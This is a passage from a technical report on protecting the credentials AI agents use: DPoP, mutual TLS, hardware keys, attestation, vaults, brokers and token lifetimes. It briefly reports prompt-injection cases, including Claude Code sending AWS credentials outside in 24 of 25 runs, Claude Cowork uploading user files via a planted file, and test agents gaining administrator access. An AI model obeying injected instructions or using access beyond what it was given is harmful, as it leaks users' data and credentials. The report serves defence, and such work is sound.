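Mutual TLS is awkward in practice because the server has to decide whether to request a certificate before it sees the token, which arrives only after the handshake. If the server requests one from everyone, web browsers tend to interrupt users with a window for choosing a certificate. Campbell and colleagues therefore expect many services to put mutual TLS on a separate host name or port.

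Renewing a certificate invalidates every access token bound to the old one, so the client has to request new tokens. This matters little if certificates last a year, but a company that replaces its agents' certificates every hour would have to replace their tokens every hour too. In versions of TLS before 1.3, the client sends its certificate unencrypted, so an observer on the network could use it to track one person's agent.

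Mutual TLS is no better than DPoP against code that runs as the client, because such code can open connections with the client's key or send its own requests over an existing connection.

### Proxies, load balancers and cost

In large services, a load balancer usually receives the client's connection, decrypts the traffic and passes each request to one of many servers behind it. This setup affects DPoP and mutual TLS differently.

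| | DPoP | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|
| What the client needs | A key pair | A key pair and a certificate, which it can sign itself |
| When the client signs | For every request | For every new connection |
| What the proof protects | The method and the address without its query | Everything sent over the connection |
| Behind a load balancer | The proof travels with the request | The load balancer must pass on the certificate's details |
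| In a browser | Works without prompting the user | Often opens a certificate window |

With mutual TLS, the connection ends at the load balancer, so the server behind it never takes part in the handshake. The load balancer typically passes the certificate's details to the server in a request header. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* that an attacker might send a forged header from outside. If the load balancer passed it through, a thief could use a stolen token without the private key for the agent's certificate. The load balancer must remove such headers from incoming requests, and the company must also protect the link between the load balancer and the servers.

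DPoP avoids this problem because its proof is a signed header that the final server can check. But that server must compare the proof's `htu` value with the address the client used. If the load balancer has rewritten that address to an internal one, the server may reject legitimate requests.

Some companies use a proxy to decrypt and inspect all traffic leaving their network. Without an agent's private key, the proxy can't complete a mutual TLS handshake for it, so the company must exempt the connection or give the proxy a key. DPoP requests pass through the proxy, but it can read the token and proof and alter the request body.

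DPoP requires more computation and data per call than mutual TLS. An agent that makes 300 calls over one connection signs once under mutual TLS and 300 times under DPoP, and the server has to verify each signature. The example proof in the standard is about 500 characters long, so 300 of them would add roughly 150 kilobytes. This overhead is small for an agent, which probably waits several seconds for its language model between calls. It matters more to a service that verifies thousands of proofs a second and has to store their identifiers.

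For most agents on people's own computers, DPoP looks like the easier choice. Mutual TLS is more attractive between servers that one company controls, particularly if the company already issues certificates to its own programs.

### Why Token Binding did not spread

An earlier method, Token Binding, tried to combine the advantages of DPoP and mutual TLS. The client created a key pair without a certificate, as in DPoP, and proved possession of the key as part of the TLS connection, as in mutual TLS, so it did not have to sign each request separately.

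Token Binding was difficult to adopt because web browsers, programming libraries and servers all had to support a new TLS feature. Campbell and colleagues reported in 2020 that developers' platforms and tools offered little support for it, which made it impractical to use with OAuth. They could build on mutual TLS immediately because web servers had supported it for years. In 2023, Fett and colleagues cited the lack of support for Token Binding as one reason for creating DPoP.

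The proposal to use Token Binding with OAuth never became a standard, and its last listed draft dates from October 2018. DPoP avoids that outcome by working inside ordinary web requests, so a client and a service can adopt it without waiting for changes to browsers or TLS. Both still have to write or install the code.

### What the OAuth security guidance asks for

The guidance from Lodderstedt and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in January 2025, is stricter about refresh tokens than about access tokens. It says authorization and resource servers "should" bind access tokens, using a method such as DPoP or mutual TLS. In IETF documents, "should" means a developer may do otherwise for a good reason, and the guidance notes that a system's architecture or performance may prevent binding. A service that issues plain bearer access tokens can therefore still follow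 the guidance.

A confidential client's refresh token must work only for that client. For a public client, the authorization server *must* either bind the refresh token to a key or replace it after each use, as GitHub does.

Replacement is easier to deploy than binding, but it only detects theft. A thief who copies the triage agent's refresh token on Friday evening, after the maintainer has closed her laptop, can get new tokens all weekend. When the agent presents its old copy on Monday, the authorization server can't determine which party is the thief, so it cancels the current refresh token. The maintainer then has to approve her agent again. If she never runs the agent again, the server never detects the theft. With a bound refresh token, the thief's first attempt would have failed unless the thief also had the key.

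The guidance also recommends two measures that fill gaps left by binding. Authorization servers should limit each access token's audience and scope to what the client needs, which reduces the harm an agent can do with its own token. They should also prefer that confidential clients authenticate with a private key instead of a shared secret. That would stop the attack described above, in which a thief combines a stolen client secret with a refresh token.

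The next version of OAuth, 2.1, is due to include this guidance but was still a draft when the guidance appeared. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025) has since begun extending the guidance to cover newly discovered attacks.

### Who supports binding in late 2026

Financial services have gone furthest in tying tokens to their holders. Semicolony's *DPoP*, a short reference page for developers, says that bearer tokens alone do not satisfy FAPI 2.0, a set of OAuth rules for banking and other sensitive services. It also says that Okta and Auth0, two widely used login products, support DPoP alongside bearer tokens. The page gives no dates or usage figures, so it doesn't show how many Okta and Auth0 customers have turned DPoP on.

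Many authorization servers publish a machine-readable list of their features, which a developer can check for DPoP and mutual TLS support. A server that supports DPoP lists the signature algorithms it accepts for proofs, and one that supports tokens bound through mutual TLS has a separate entry for that. These entries describe only the authorization server, and the binding has no effect unless the resource servers check it.

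MCP does not yet require tokens to be bound to their holders. Under its June 2025 specification, clients must send their tokens in a header that begins "Authorization: Bearer" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). DPoP tokens normally use a different label, so a client that follows this rule exactly cannot use DPoP in the standard way.

The 28 July 2026 revision of the MCP specification changed several parts of authorization but did not add holder binding. Reyes (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, describes six authorization changes in the release candidate, none of which ties a token to a key, and Arcade's sample request still carries a bearer token. Model Context Protocol (2026) now describes client credentials as "bound to the authorization server that issued them", which is easy to misread as holder binding. This change prevents a client from presenting one server's credentials to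 another, but it doesn't stop a thief from using copied credentials at the server that issued them.

DPoP is instead being added to MCP as an extension. MCP's directory of working groups lists DPoP among the tasks of a group marked "Completed". However, MCP's 2026 roadmap still includes finalizing DPoP and encouraging its adoption, and the project assigns that work to a new group on agent identity that was still forming. The first group may have finished a draft that the maintainers have yet to approve. In November 2026, Ganesan still described MCP authorization as issuing bearer tokens by default.

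A finished extension would protect only one part of an agent's route to GitHub. The agent's token for the MCP server could be bound, but the server might still use an ordinary personal access token for GitHub. Someone who broke into the server could copy the GitHub token and use it anywhere.

DPoP is also designed for web requests, but an MCP server on the user's own machine often communicates directly with the agent's program. EPOP, an individual draft proposal posted with the IETF (2026) in July, would combine the token and the proof in one signed object and replace the web-specific fields with a general description of the request. Publication there doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it.

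The greater obstacle is that many agents do not use OAuth. DPoP and mutual TLS binding apply to tokens from an authorization server, not to API keys and personal access tokens. Only about 35% of the MCP servers in Skverer's survey could have adopted either method without first changing the kind of credential they accept, even if every server with an unidentified credential type had used OAuth.

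## Where the holder's private key is kept

Holder binding protects a token only if the private key is harder to copy than the token. Neither DPoP nor mutual TLS requires clients to keep the key anywhere in particular. A service can't tell from a signature whether the key is in a text file or in a chip that doesn't let it be copied out.

### Four places to keep a key

Suppose malware runs under the maintainer's user account for an hour before she removes it. What the intruder can do afterwards depends largely on where the triage agent's key was stored.

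| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Who can ask it to sign | What the intruder keeps after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file beside the token | Any program running under her account | Anyone with a copy | The key, until someone cancels it |
| An operating-system keystore without special hardware | An administrator, and malware that gets around the keystore's checks | Programs that the operating system allows | The key, if the malware copied it |
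| A security chip | Nobody, unless the chip has a flaw or someone attacks it physically | Usually any program running under her account | Signatures made in advance, and any session tied to the intruder's own key |
| A protected cloud environment or separate key service | Nobody outside it, unless it has a flaw | Code inside the environment, or anyone who can log in to the key service | The same as for a chip, plus any stolen login for the key service |

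A keystore, such as Apple's Keychain, encrypts secrets and controls which programs may use them. Okta recommends storing refresh tokens in one. The secret is then no longer in the configuration file, so it isn't exposed if an agent reads the whole file or publishes it with the project, as in the accidents described earlier.

Malware is harder to stop. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) argue that software alone cannot reliably prevent the theft of browser cookies on any operating system, because malware can read the files and memory that hold them. They work for Google, which had tried a software defense. According to Okta, Chrome began encrypting sensitive browser data in a new way in 2024, and infostealer developers quickly found ways around it.

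A security chip creates the key and signs with it. On Windows machines the chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and on Apple's it is the Secure Enclave. The key never enters the computer's ordinary memory, so malware cannot copy it from there. But malware can probably still use it to sign. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard, warns that any program running as the user will likely be able to request signatures. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, gives a similar warning.

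During that hour, the malware can do nearly everything it could do with a copy of the key. The chip limits what the attacker can do afterwards and makes the access harder to sell, because a buyer elsewhere cannot use the key. W3C adds that attackers who must work on the victim's machine are easier to detect.

Some cloud processors support confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the rest of the server, including the cloud provider's own software. A company can also keep the private key in a separate service that signs on request. The agent's program must log in to that service, however, and if it uses an API key stored in an environment variable, a thief who copies the API key can request signatures from anywhere. The company can still revoke the API key without replacing the private key, and the service can log each request.

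### AWS request signing

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a well-designed scheme for signing requests, but it relies on a secret that can be copied. Each AWS access key consists of a key ID and a secret. A program signs its requests with the secret but never sends the secret itself.

The signatures use HMAC, a calculation that combines a message with a secret to produce a short code. Without the secret, nobody can produce the right code for a new message. AWS describes the process:

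1. The program arranges the request in a standard form, which includes the method, the address, the query, certain headers and a hash of the body. It then hashes the whole thing.
2. It adds the time, along with the region and service that the request is for.
3. It derives a signing key from the secret in four rounds, using each result as the key for the next.
4. It uses the signing key to compute the HMAC of the text from step 2, and sends the result with the request and the key ID.

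For a request to S3, Amazon's storage service, on 5 December 2026, step 3 would be:

```
k1          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, "20261205")
k2          = HMAC(k1, "us-east-1")
k3          = HMAC(k2, "s3")
signing key = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
```

AWS repeats the calculation and accepts the request if the signatures match.

In some ways this is stronger than DPoP. The signature normally covers the query and the body (though S3 lets the program leave the body unsigned), so an interceptor couldn't turn a request to read a file into a request to delete it. AWS also rejects most requests that arrive more than five minutes after the time written in them, which limits how long a captured request can be replayed. A thief who obtained the derived signing key could use it for only one service, in one region, on one day.

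Signing requests doesn't help if a thief copies the original secret. The strangers in the Dragos study could use the decoy AWS keys because each prompt contained everything needed to sign requests. A newer version of AWS's signing scheme uses a key pair, so AWS needs to store only the public key. But the program that signs the requests calculates the private key from the same secret, so anyone who copies the secret can calculate the private key too.

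Leaked AWS keys can remain usable for years. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports a test of 10,616 keys that had appeared in public since August 2022. All had worked when the company first found them, and 88% still worked on 10 August 2026. Among the 2,903 working keys whose creation date the researchers could read, the median age was five years. AWS had identified 929 of the working keys as exposed and restricted what they could do, but had not disabled them.

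Truffle Security sells a tool for investigating leaked AWS keys, but its own data suggest that most of the exposed accounts are unimportant, since the median account it could check had a July bill of three cents. Owners of busy accounts probably replace leaked keys sooner. Still, 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account.

Replacing a key promptly may also be too slow. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* describes a November 2025 incident in which attackers found long-lived AWS keys in publicly accessible storage and used them to gain administrator access in less than ten minutes.

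### Device Bound Session Credentials in Chrome

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) use a security chip to protect browser logins. With DBSC, the session cookie that infostealers look for lasts only minutes, and the browser needs the chip's key to renew it. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, sets out the process for web developers:

1. The maintainer logs in to a website. The site sends an ordinary cookie and a header that asks Chrome to register the session.
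2. Chrome has the chip create a key pair and sends the public key to the site.
3. The site records the public key and replaces the cookie with a short-lived one. In Rubery's example, the new cookie lasts ten minutes.
4. When that cookie expires, Chrome holds back her next request and asks the site for a new cookie.
5. The site replies with a challenge, a value that Chrome must sign. The chip signs it, and Chrome returns the signature.
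6. The site checks the signature against the recorded public key and issues another ten-minute cookie. Chrome then sends the request it was holding.

The cookie is still a bearer credential, so a thief who copies it can use it elsewhere for up to ten minutes. In return, the chip signs only once per renewal. Rubery notes that programs on a computer share its TPM, and that too many requests can exceed the chip's rate limit. An agent that signed a DPoP proof in the chip for each of 300 quick calls would be more likely to reach that limit.

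#### What DBSC leaves open

Malware that stays on the machine can copy each new cookie or use the chip to sign. According to the W3C draft, malware that is already there when the user logs in can register the session with a key of its own, which would let the intruder keep renewing the cookie even after the user has removed the malware. The site can't detect the substitution, because Chrome gives it no evidence of where the key is stored. Google left that evidence out to protect privacy, since websites might use it to recognize a device.

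A session gets no protection if the computer has no suitable chip, because the site then continues with an ordinary cookie. Sites can also keep a second, long-lived cookie in case the chip is busy or the renewal fails. Rubery's design requires the short-lived cookie for sensitive operations. A site that accepted the long-lived cookie for those operations would be open to the original attack again.

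#### Rollout and results

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Google announced DBSC |
| August 2025 | W3C published the first public draft of the standard |
| October 2025 | Google began a second public trial, due to end in early February 2026 |
| 9 April 2026 | Google announced public availability in Chrome on Windows |
| 28 May 2026 | Google announced general availability on Windows, on by default for its Workspace business customers |

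According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the May release also covers personal accounts. Google's pages differ on the first Windows version, with Ackerman and colleagues giving Chrome 146 and Rubery giving Chrome 145 in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme quotes release notes that describe a gradual rollout starting with 145, which probably explains the difference. The Mac rollout, also gradual, began with Chrome 147.

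Google has not published a figure for how much DBSC reduces theft. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" among protected sessions but don't say how they measured it. Simply comparing protected and unprotected sessions could mislead, because protected sessions tend to run on newer computers with up-to-date browsers. Google could make a better comparison, because it has placed some Mac users in a control group without DBSC. Helme discovered the control group when DBSC would not work on his Mac.

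Report URI, which collects security reports from websites, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were bound to a device, according to Helme (2026) in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*. Helme notes that the company's users are mostly developers and security professionals, so other sites may see a different share.

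DBSC protects browser cookies, so it does little for an agent that calls services directly. Companies can require it for Google's business applications, but Google's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding* says this option does not apply to mobile apps or APIs. Vercel, a hosting company, is therefore introducing DBSC for browser logins and preparing DPoP for its command-line tool (Zorz, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*). A coding agent would use this kind of tool.

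### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives a service evidence of how a client protects its key. In a typical design, the service sends a random value, and the client's chip then signs a statement that the new private key was created inside the chip and cannot leave it. The statement includes the random value and the matching public key, and the chip signs it with a separate key that its manufacturer has certified. A verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate, checks the random value to confirm that the statement is new, and reports the result to the service.

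The IETF has standardized the roles in this exchange and a common format for the evidence, called the Entity Attestation Token. Apple, Android, TPM chips and the main confidential-computing systems each have their own kind of attestation. In confidential computing, the evidence can include a hash of the software the machine loaded, so a service can refuse a machine running a modified version.

DBSC allows keys to be substituted at login. Attestation could prevent this if the site required a key in approved hardware and could tell that the hardware was the user's own. The FIDO Alliance mentions a proposed extension to DBSC that would add attestation for companies. However, several services could use the attestation evidence to recognize the same device, which would reduce the user's privacy.

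Attestation describes the key and sometimes the software, but it can't show that the agent is behaving well. A prompt injection changes the model's input without changing the program, so the program's hash stays the same. Ganesan also notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature from the chip. A service could therefore receive perfect evidence about the maintainer's TPM along with a valid signature that malware requested.

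### Credentials based on where a program runs

A program on a server normally needs an initial secret to obtain its other credentials, and that secret has to be stored somewhere. Workload identity avoids the need for this secret by giving a program credentials based on what it is and where it is running. The best-known open standard for workload identity is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone.

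Suppose the triage agent runs on a company's servers. When it starts, it requests an identity from a small trusted program on the same machine. That program uses the operating system to identify the requesting process, then checks the process against the company's rules. A rule might require a particular software image running under a particular account. If the process matches, it receives a short-lived credential with a name such as `spiffe://example.org/triage-agent`, and it gets a new one before the old one expires.

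A SPIFFE credential is either a certificate with a private key, which the agent can use for mutual TLS, or a signed bearer token. A company that adopts SPIFFE no longer needs an initial secret, but it gets holder binding only if it uses the certificates.

The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is developing standards for using workload identities across different clouds and companies. One of its drafts covers AI agents by treating them as workloads. Ganesan objects that this draft doesn't tie the agent's key to a device or to a human who approved the agent's access, and that workload identity in general is poorly suited to developers' laptops.

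When an identity is based on location, an intruder in that location may also be able to use it, as one of OpenAI's test agents did with a Hugging Face machine's temporary credentials.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

The *Agent Authenticator*, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, combines hardware keys, attestation and human approval in one design for agents. It is modeled on passkeys, the key pairs that replace passwords on many websites. Each passkey works for only one site, and the browser sends the device the identity of the site it is connected to, so a fake site cannot trick the user into logging in to the real one. An agent can't use a passkey on its own because every login requires a human gesture, such as a fingerprint.

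#### Keys and destinations

The design separates the agent, the runtime and the authenticator. The agent and anything it starts are untrusted. The runtime launches the agent and controls its network connections. The authenticator runs separately with its own privileges, keeps the keys in secure hardware and decides whether to sign.

The model can request an action, but the runtime gives the authenticator the request's destination, which it takes from the encrypted connection itself. If a stranger writes an issue that tricks the triage agent into contacting a server that imitates GitHub, the authenticator has no key for that server and cannot sign in to it. The stranger could still trick the agent into misusing GitHub itself, within the agent's permissions.

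Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose a similar separation in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*. They put an agent's keys in a "credential wallet" that runs as its own process. The wallet gives the same message whenever it refuses a request, so that an attacker cannot learn its rules by trying different requests. They say this design can make it impossible to leak a private key through the model's context, but acknowledge that a wallet does not remove every risk.

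#### Assurance levels

Ganesan doesn't expect every service to understand each manufacturer's attestation. The authenticator would convert the evidence into one of four levels:

| Level | How the key is protected |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In software only |
| AL1 | In an operating-system keystore without isolated hardware, or by cloud workload identity alone |
| AL2 | In dedicated hardware such as a TPM or Secure Enclave, with no isolation of the other software |
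| AL3 | In a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime |

A service could then set a simple rule, such as requiring AL2 and a human's approval to publish a software package. A laptop would typically reach AL2.

#### Human-signed mandates

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent's key may be used for. It lists the permitted services and actions, the minimum assurance level, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may pass on part of its authority, and an expiry date. If GitHub supported the design, the maintainer could set up her agent as follows:

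1. The runtime asks GitHub to register the agent, and GitHub returns a random value.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair that works only for GitHub and produces an attestation that includes the random value.
3. The maintainer reads the mandate in plain language, perhaps on her phone, and signs it with her own passkey. It might permit labeling issues in one repository until Friday and require her approval to close any.
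4. GitHub checks the attestation, her signature and the mandate. It stores the agent's public key as a separate credential, which she can revoke without affecting her own login.

When the agent later tries to label an issue, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a statement that names the service and the action. The statement also contains a new challenge from GitHub and a counter that must rise each time. If the counter does not rise, GitHub revokes the key because someone may have cloned it. Otherwise, GitHub issues a short-lived access token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

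To close an issue, the agent would need the maintainer to approve that specific action on her own device. Her approval covers a hash of the signed statement, so nobody can reuse it for a different action. GitHub would still have to restrict the resulting token to closing that issue, because a DPoP proof does not cover the body of a request.

The authenticator also records each action it signs or refuses, and links the entries so that later changes are detectable. From this record, the maintainer could tell which agent had closed an issue and under which mandate, but not whether a stranger had told the agent to close it.

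#### An unbuilt design

Ganesan has not built a complete version of the design or measured its speed, cost or ease of use. The security argument is informal, and a formal proof is left to future work. The design also requires services to accept a new kind of login. For services that don't, the authenticator would obtain ordinary tokens and keep them away from the model, but they would still be bearer tokens.

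Frequent approval requests might lead people to approve without reading. The design limits these requests to actions listed in the mandate, but Ganesan says user studies are needed to find out whether people would check them carefully. On a laptop, the authenticator must also recognize requests from programs that it launched. This check runs in software, so it is weaker than the protection of the key.

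The threat model excludes four cases:

- an attacker with administrator or kernel (core operating system) privileges on the developer's machine
- physical attacks on the secure hardware
- a compromised identity provider, the service that manages a company's logins
- a human who knowingly approves a harmful action

The first exclusion matters most for capable agents. The design treats the agent as untrusted, but an agent that gained administrator rights on the laptop could defeat the software check and have the authenticator sign whatever the mandate allowed without fresh approval. OpenAI's test agents gained administrator access, though on servers rather than a developer's laptop.

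## Keeping credentials away from the agent and making them short-lived

Hardware keys protect a token only if the service binds it to the key, and most credentials agents use today are plain bearer strings. A company can still store those strings where the agent can't read them and limit how long a stolen copy works.

A credential has little protection once an agent can read it, as an exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step telling the agent to send the machine's AWS credentials to an outside address. In 25 further runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The model had little reason to be suspicious because the request came from its own user. Anthropic concluded that only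 limits outside the model would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

### Vaults

A vault, or secrets manager, stores encrypted credentials and releases them according to rules. Many vaults use envelope encryption, which encrypts each secret with its own data key and then encrypts that data key with a master key held in a separate service. A thief who copies only the vault's database can't read the secrets, but one who gets into the running system may be able to make it decrypt them. Vercel (2026) reported that in April an intruder listed and decrypted environment variables that nobody had marked as sensitive. The intruder had started from an outside AI tool that an employee used.

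The vault's access policy specifies which program may use which secret. The triage agent's entry might cover only one GitHub token. The agent's program has to identify itself to the vault, ideally through workload identity so that it doesn't need another stored secret. The vault also keeps an audit log of every use, so the company can work out after a break-in which credentials it must replace.

Rotation means replacing a credential on a schedule or after a suspected leak. Someone creates a new credential, switches the programs over to it and cancels the old one. If they forget the last step, any leaked copy keeps working. Rotation is much easier when credentials are kept in a vault than when they are copied into configuration files on many laptops. Trail of Bits found that some such files were readable by every user of the machine.

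If an agent fetches its token from a vault before each request, the token can still end up in the model's context or in a log. To prevent that, a separate program has to use the token on the agent's behalf.

### A request through a credential broker

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype broker that handles requests in roughly this way. With such a broker, the triage agent would label issue 12 as follows:

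1. The agent's program opens a session with the broker. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so the agent cannot simply claim to be another program.
2. The model asks to label the issue and names a connection, such as "github-triage". It knows the connection's name but not the token.
3. The broker checks the request's destination, method and path against the rules for that connection. It can also check the body.
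4. If the request passes, the broker takes the token from the vault, adds it and sends the request to GitHub.
5. The broker removes any credentials from GitHub's reply, records the request and returns the rest to the agent.

Commercial products already use similar designs. In Docker's sandboxes for agents, a proxy on the user's machine adds the real credential to outgoing requests, while the agent sees only a placeholder. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps OAuth tokens in a vault outside the sandbox where Claude's code runs. A proxy finds the right token for each session and makes the call.

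Brokers differ in how strictly they check requests. Jin and colleagues argue that a broker that forwards anything to an approved host gives the agent too much freedom, so theirs can require a request's body to match a fixed format. The maintainer's broker could accept a request that changes only the labels and reject one that closes the issue, even though GitHub offers no scope that narrow. But somebody has to write and maintain a description of every permitted request.

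In Jin and colleagues' tests of web requests, an API key leaked in every trial when the agent held it and in none when a broker did. The broker added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical request. The tests used fixed prompts that asked for the key, so they don't show how often agents leak keys in ordinary use. They also don't show whether the broker prevents misuse, because no unauthorized request succeeded even when the agent held the key.

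### What a broker has to get right

The broker's code, its rules, the vault and the barrier between the broker and the agent all have to work. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks administrator access to the machine, since an administrator could read the broker's memory or replace the program. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts the broker in a separate container beside each agent. An intruder who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker but can't copy the keys, and the broker limits the rate, size and destination of those requests.

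Restricting which addresses an agent can contact does not always prevent data theft. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The upload passed the network check because it went to an approved address, and the user's own credentials never leaked. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

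A broker also can't stop an agent with open network access from sending other data elsewhere. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* found that the vault in Anthropic's hosted service kept credentials out of the sandbox, but the sandbox could reach the whole internet by default.

#### When one broker holds many customers' secrets

Composio connects agents to services such as GitHub, Gmail and Slack, and stores its customers' tokens. In May 2026 an intruder reached the place where Composio kept those credentials ready for use. Material Security's *The Composio breach* reports that Composio revoked 5,001 GitHub tokens that the intruder had compromised and 5,241 API keys that might have leaked. Only twelve Gmail tokens were affected.

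Composio (2026) also replaced its encryption keys and deleted every API key created before a cutoff on 22 May. It then restricted the remaining keys to internet addresses that each customer had recently used. The theft affected companies whose own systems were secure. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), for example, says that the intruder obtained GitHub tokens belonging to a few of its customers.

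Composio later introduced envelope encryption and began storing keys as hashes, according to its blog. Hashing works for a key that a service only needs to recognize when a customer presents it. A broker can't hash the GitHub tokens it holds, because it must send them to GitHub in full. It therefore needs a way to recover the original tokens, which an intruder with enough control of the broker can also use.

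A host's own credentials can be just as dangerous. AuthZed describes a flaw that GitGuardian found in October 2025 at Smithery, which hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed a single token that gave control of more than 3,000 apps.

Composio, Drift and OpenCode Console all held credentials for many companies. A company that runs its own broker keeps its credentials out of shared stores like these, but it has to maintain the broker and detect break-ins itself, which a small team may do worse than a specialist.

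### The Corvic experiments

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested the vault and broker made by their company, Corvic, and reported the results in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They ran test code in the sandbox where an agent's code would run, and gave it one connector (a stored connection to a particular service) at a time. The first was for FRED, an economic data service, and the second was for GitHub.

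The code ran 16 probes in seven areas. The researchers decided in advance what each result should be. The code searched its environment variables and twelve common locations for credential files. It sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and to services unrelated to the connector. It also tried to reach the internal addresses where cloud machines get their credentials.

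All 16 probes had the expected security outcome. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code never had the token, and none of the three websites received a credential. Neither connector was for OpenAI's service, which rejected the code's requests because they carried no key. The cloud addresses did not respond.

The FRED connector was misconfigured and put its key in a header, but FRED expects the key in the web address. FRED rejected the request, and no secret leaked. The researchers scored this separately as a functional failure. Such a failure could still lead to a leak if a frustrated user pastes the key into the conversation to finish the task.

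Kenney and colleagues say that their sample is small and can't show how often the product would fail. They didn't test redirects, the theft of refresh tokens or an attack on a service that a connector is allowed to contact. They also didn't verify the vault's encryption or the separation between customers, which matter most in a break-in like Composio's. None of the probes had an agent under prompt injection try to misuse its connector, a test the researchers consider the most valuable next step.

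They also rated eight threats before and after adding a vault. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| The agent sends a credential to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| The agent finds a credential where its code runs | 20 | 4 |
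| A connector has too much permission | 20 | 15 |
| A thief replays a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages leak a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Someone misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are expert judgments rather than measurements, so they only help to rank the threats. A fall from 20 to 4 doesn't mean that four-fifths of the risk is gone. The rating for excessive permission is the most believable because it isn't favorable to the product. It falls only from 20 to 15, the highest remaining score, because a token with permission to delete data keeps that permission when it is stored in a vault.

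In the PocketOS incident, a vault would have kept the agent from finding the token in an unrelated file. But if someone had given the agent a connector for managing web domains, the token behind it would still have allowed the agent to delete the database. Preventing that would have required either a narrower token or a broker that rejected deletion requests.

### Narrower permissions and separate identities

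Kenney and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's permissions by using separate identities for reading and writing. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), similarly suggests separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act.

The maintainer could divide her triage work between two programs. The first, an agent, reads the issues with a read-only token and returns an issue number and a label. The second holds the token for editing issues but never reads what strangers wrote. It accepts only labels from a fixed list and can't close anything. A stranger who takes control of the agent through an issue could mislabel issues, but could not close two hundred of them.

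This works only if the message between the two programs is tightly restricted. If the first agent could send free text to a second language model, that text might include the stranger's instructions.

Narrow permissions also let companies use agents in more places. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. But Anthropic doesn't rely on narrow tokens alone. It argues that limiting a token involves an assumption about what the model can't do with it, and that such assumptions become less safe as models improve. That is a good reason to hide the token as well as limit it. The Hugging Face break-in showed how much a stolen credential's permissions can matter.

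Companies can also require a person to approve risky actions. This works poorly if approval requests are frequent, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, such as deleting important records.

### How much a short lifetime helps

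Suppose a thief steals a token at a random moment in its lifetime L and can use it immediately. The owner revokes it after a delay D. The thief can use the token until it expires or the owner revokes it, whichever comes first.

The token's remaining life is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. If D is at least as long as L, the token expires first, and the thief can use it for L/2 on average.

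If D is shorter than L, there are two possibilities. With probability D/L, the token expires before the owner revokes it, and the thief has it for D/2 on average. Otherwise, the thief has it for the full delay D. Together these give:

`mean usable time = (D/L) × (D/2) + (1 − D/L) × D = D − D²/(2L)`

If a thief steals a 90-day token at a random point in its life and the owner revokes it ten days later, the thief can use it for an average of 10 − 100/180, or about 9.4 days. With a one-hour token, the average would be 30 minutes.

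| Token lifetime | Mean usable time if revoked after 10 days | Mean usable time if revoked after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 56 minutes |
| 30 days | 8.3 days | Just under 1 hour |
| 90 days | 9.4 days | Just under 1 hour |
| No expiry | 10 days | 1 hour |

Cutting a token's lifetime from 90 days to 30 shortens a thief's access by only about a day, because the owner usually revokes the token before it would have expired. Access time falls much more when the lifetime is far shorter than the time it takes to discover a theft. The same calculation applies to an API key that never expires but that its owner replaces every 30 or 90 days.

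A one-hour token found in last week's log has expired, so a thief can't use it. But a token stolen with half an hour left gives an automated attack ample time. One such attack used stolen AWS keys to gain administrator access in under ten minutes.

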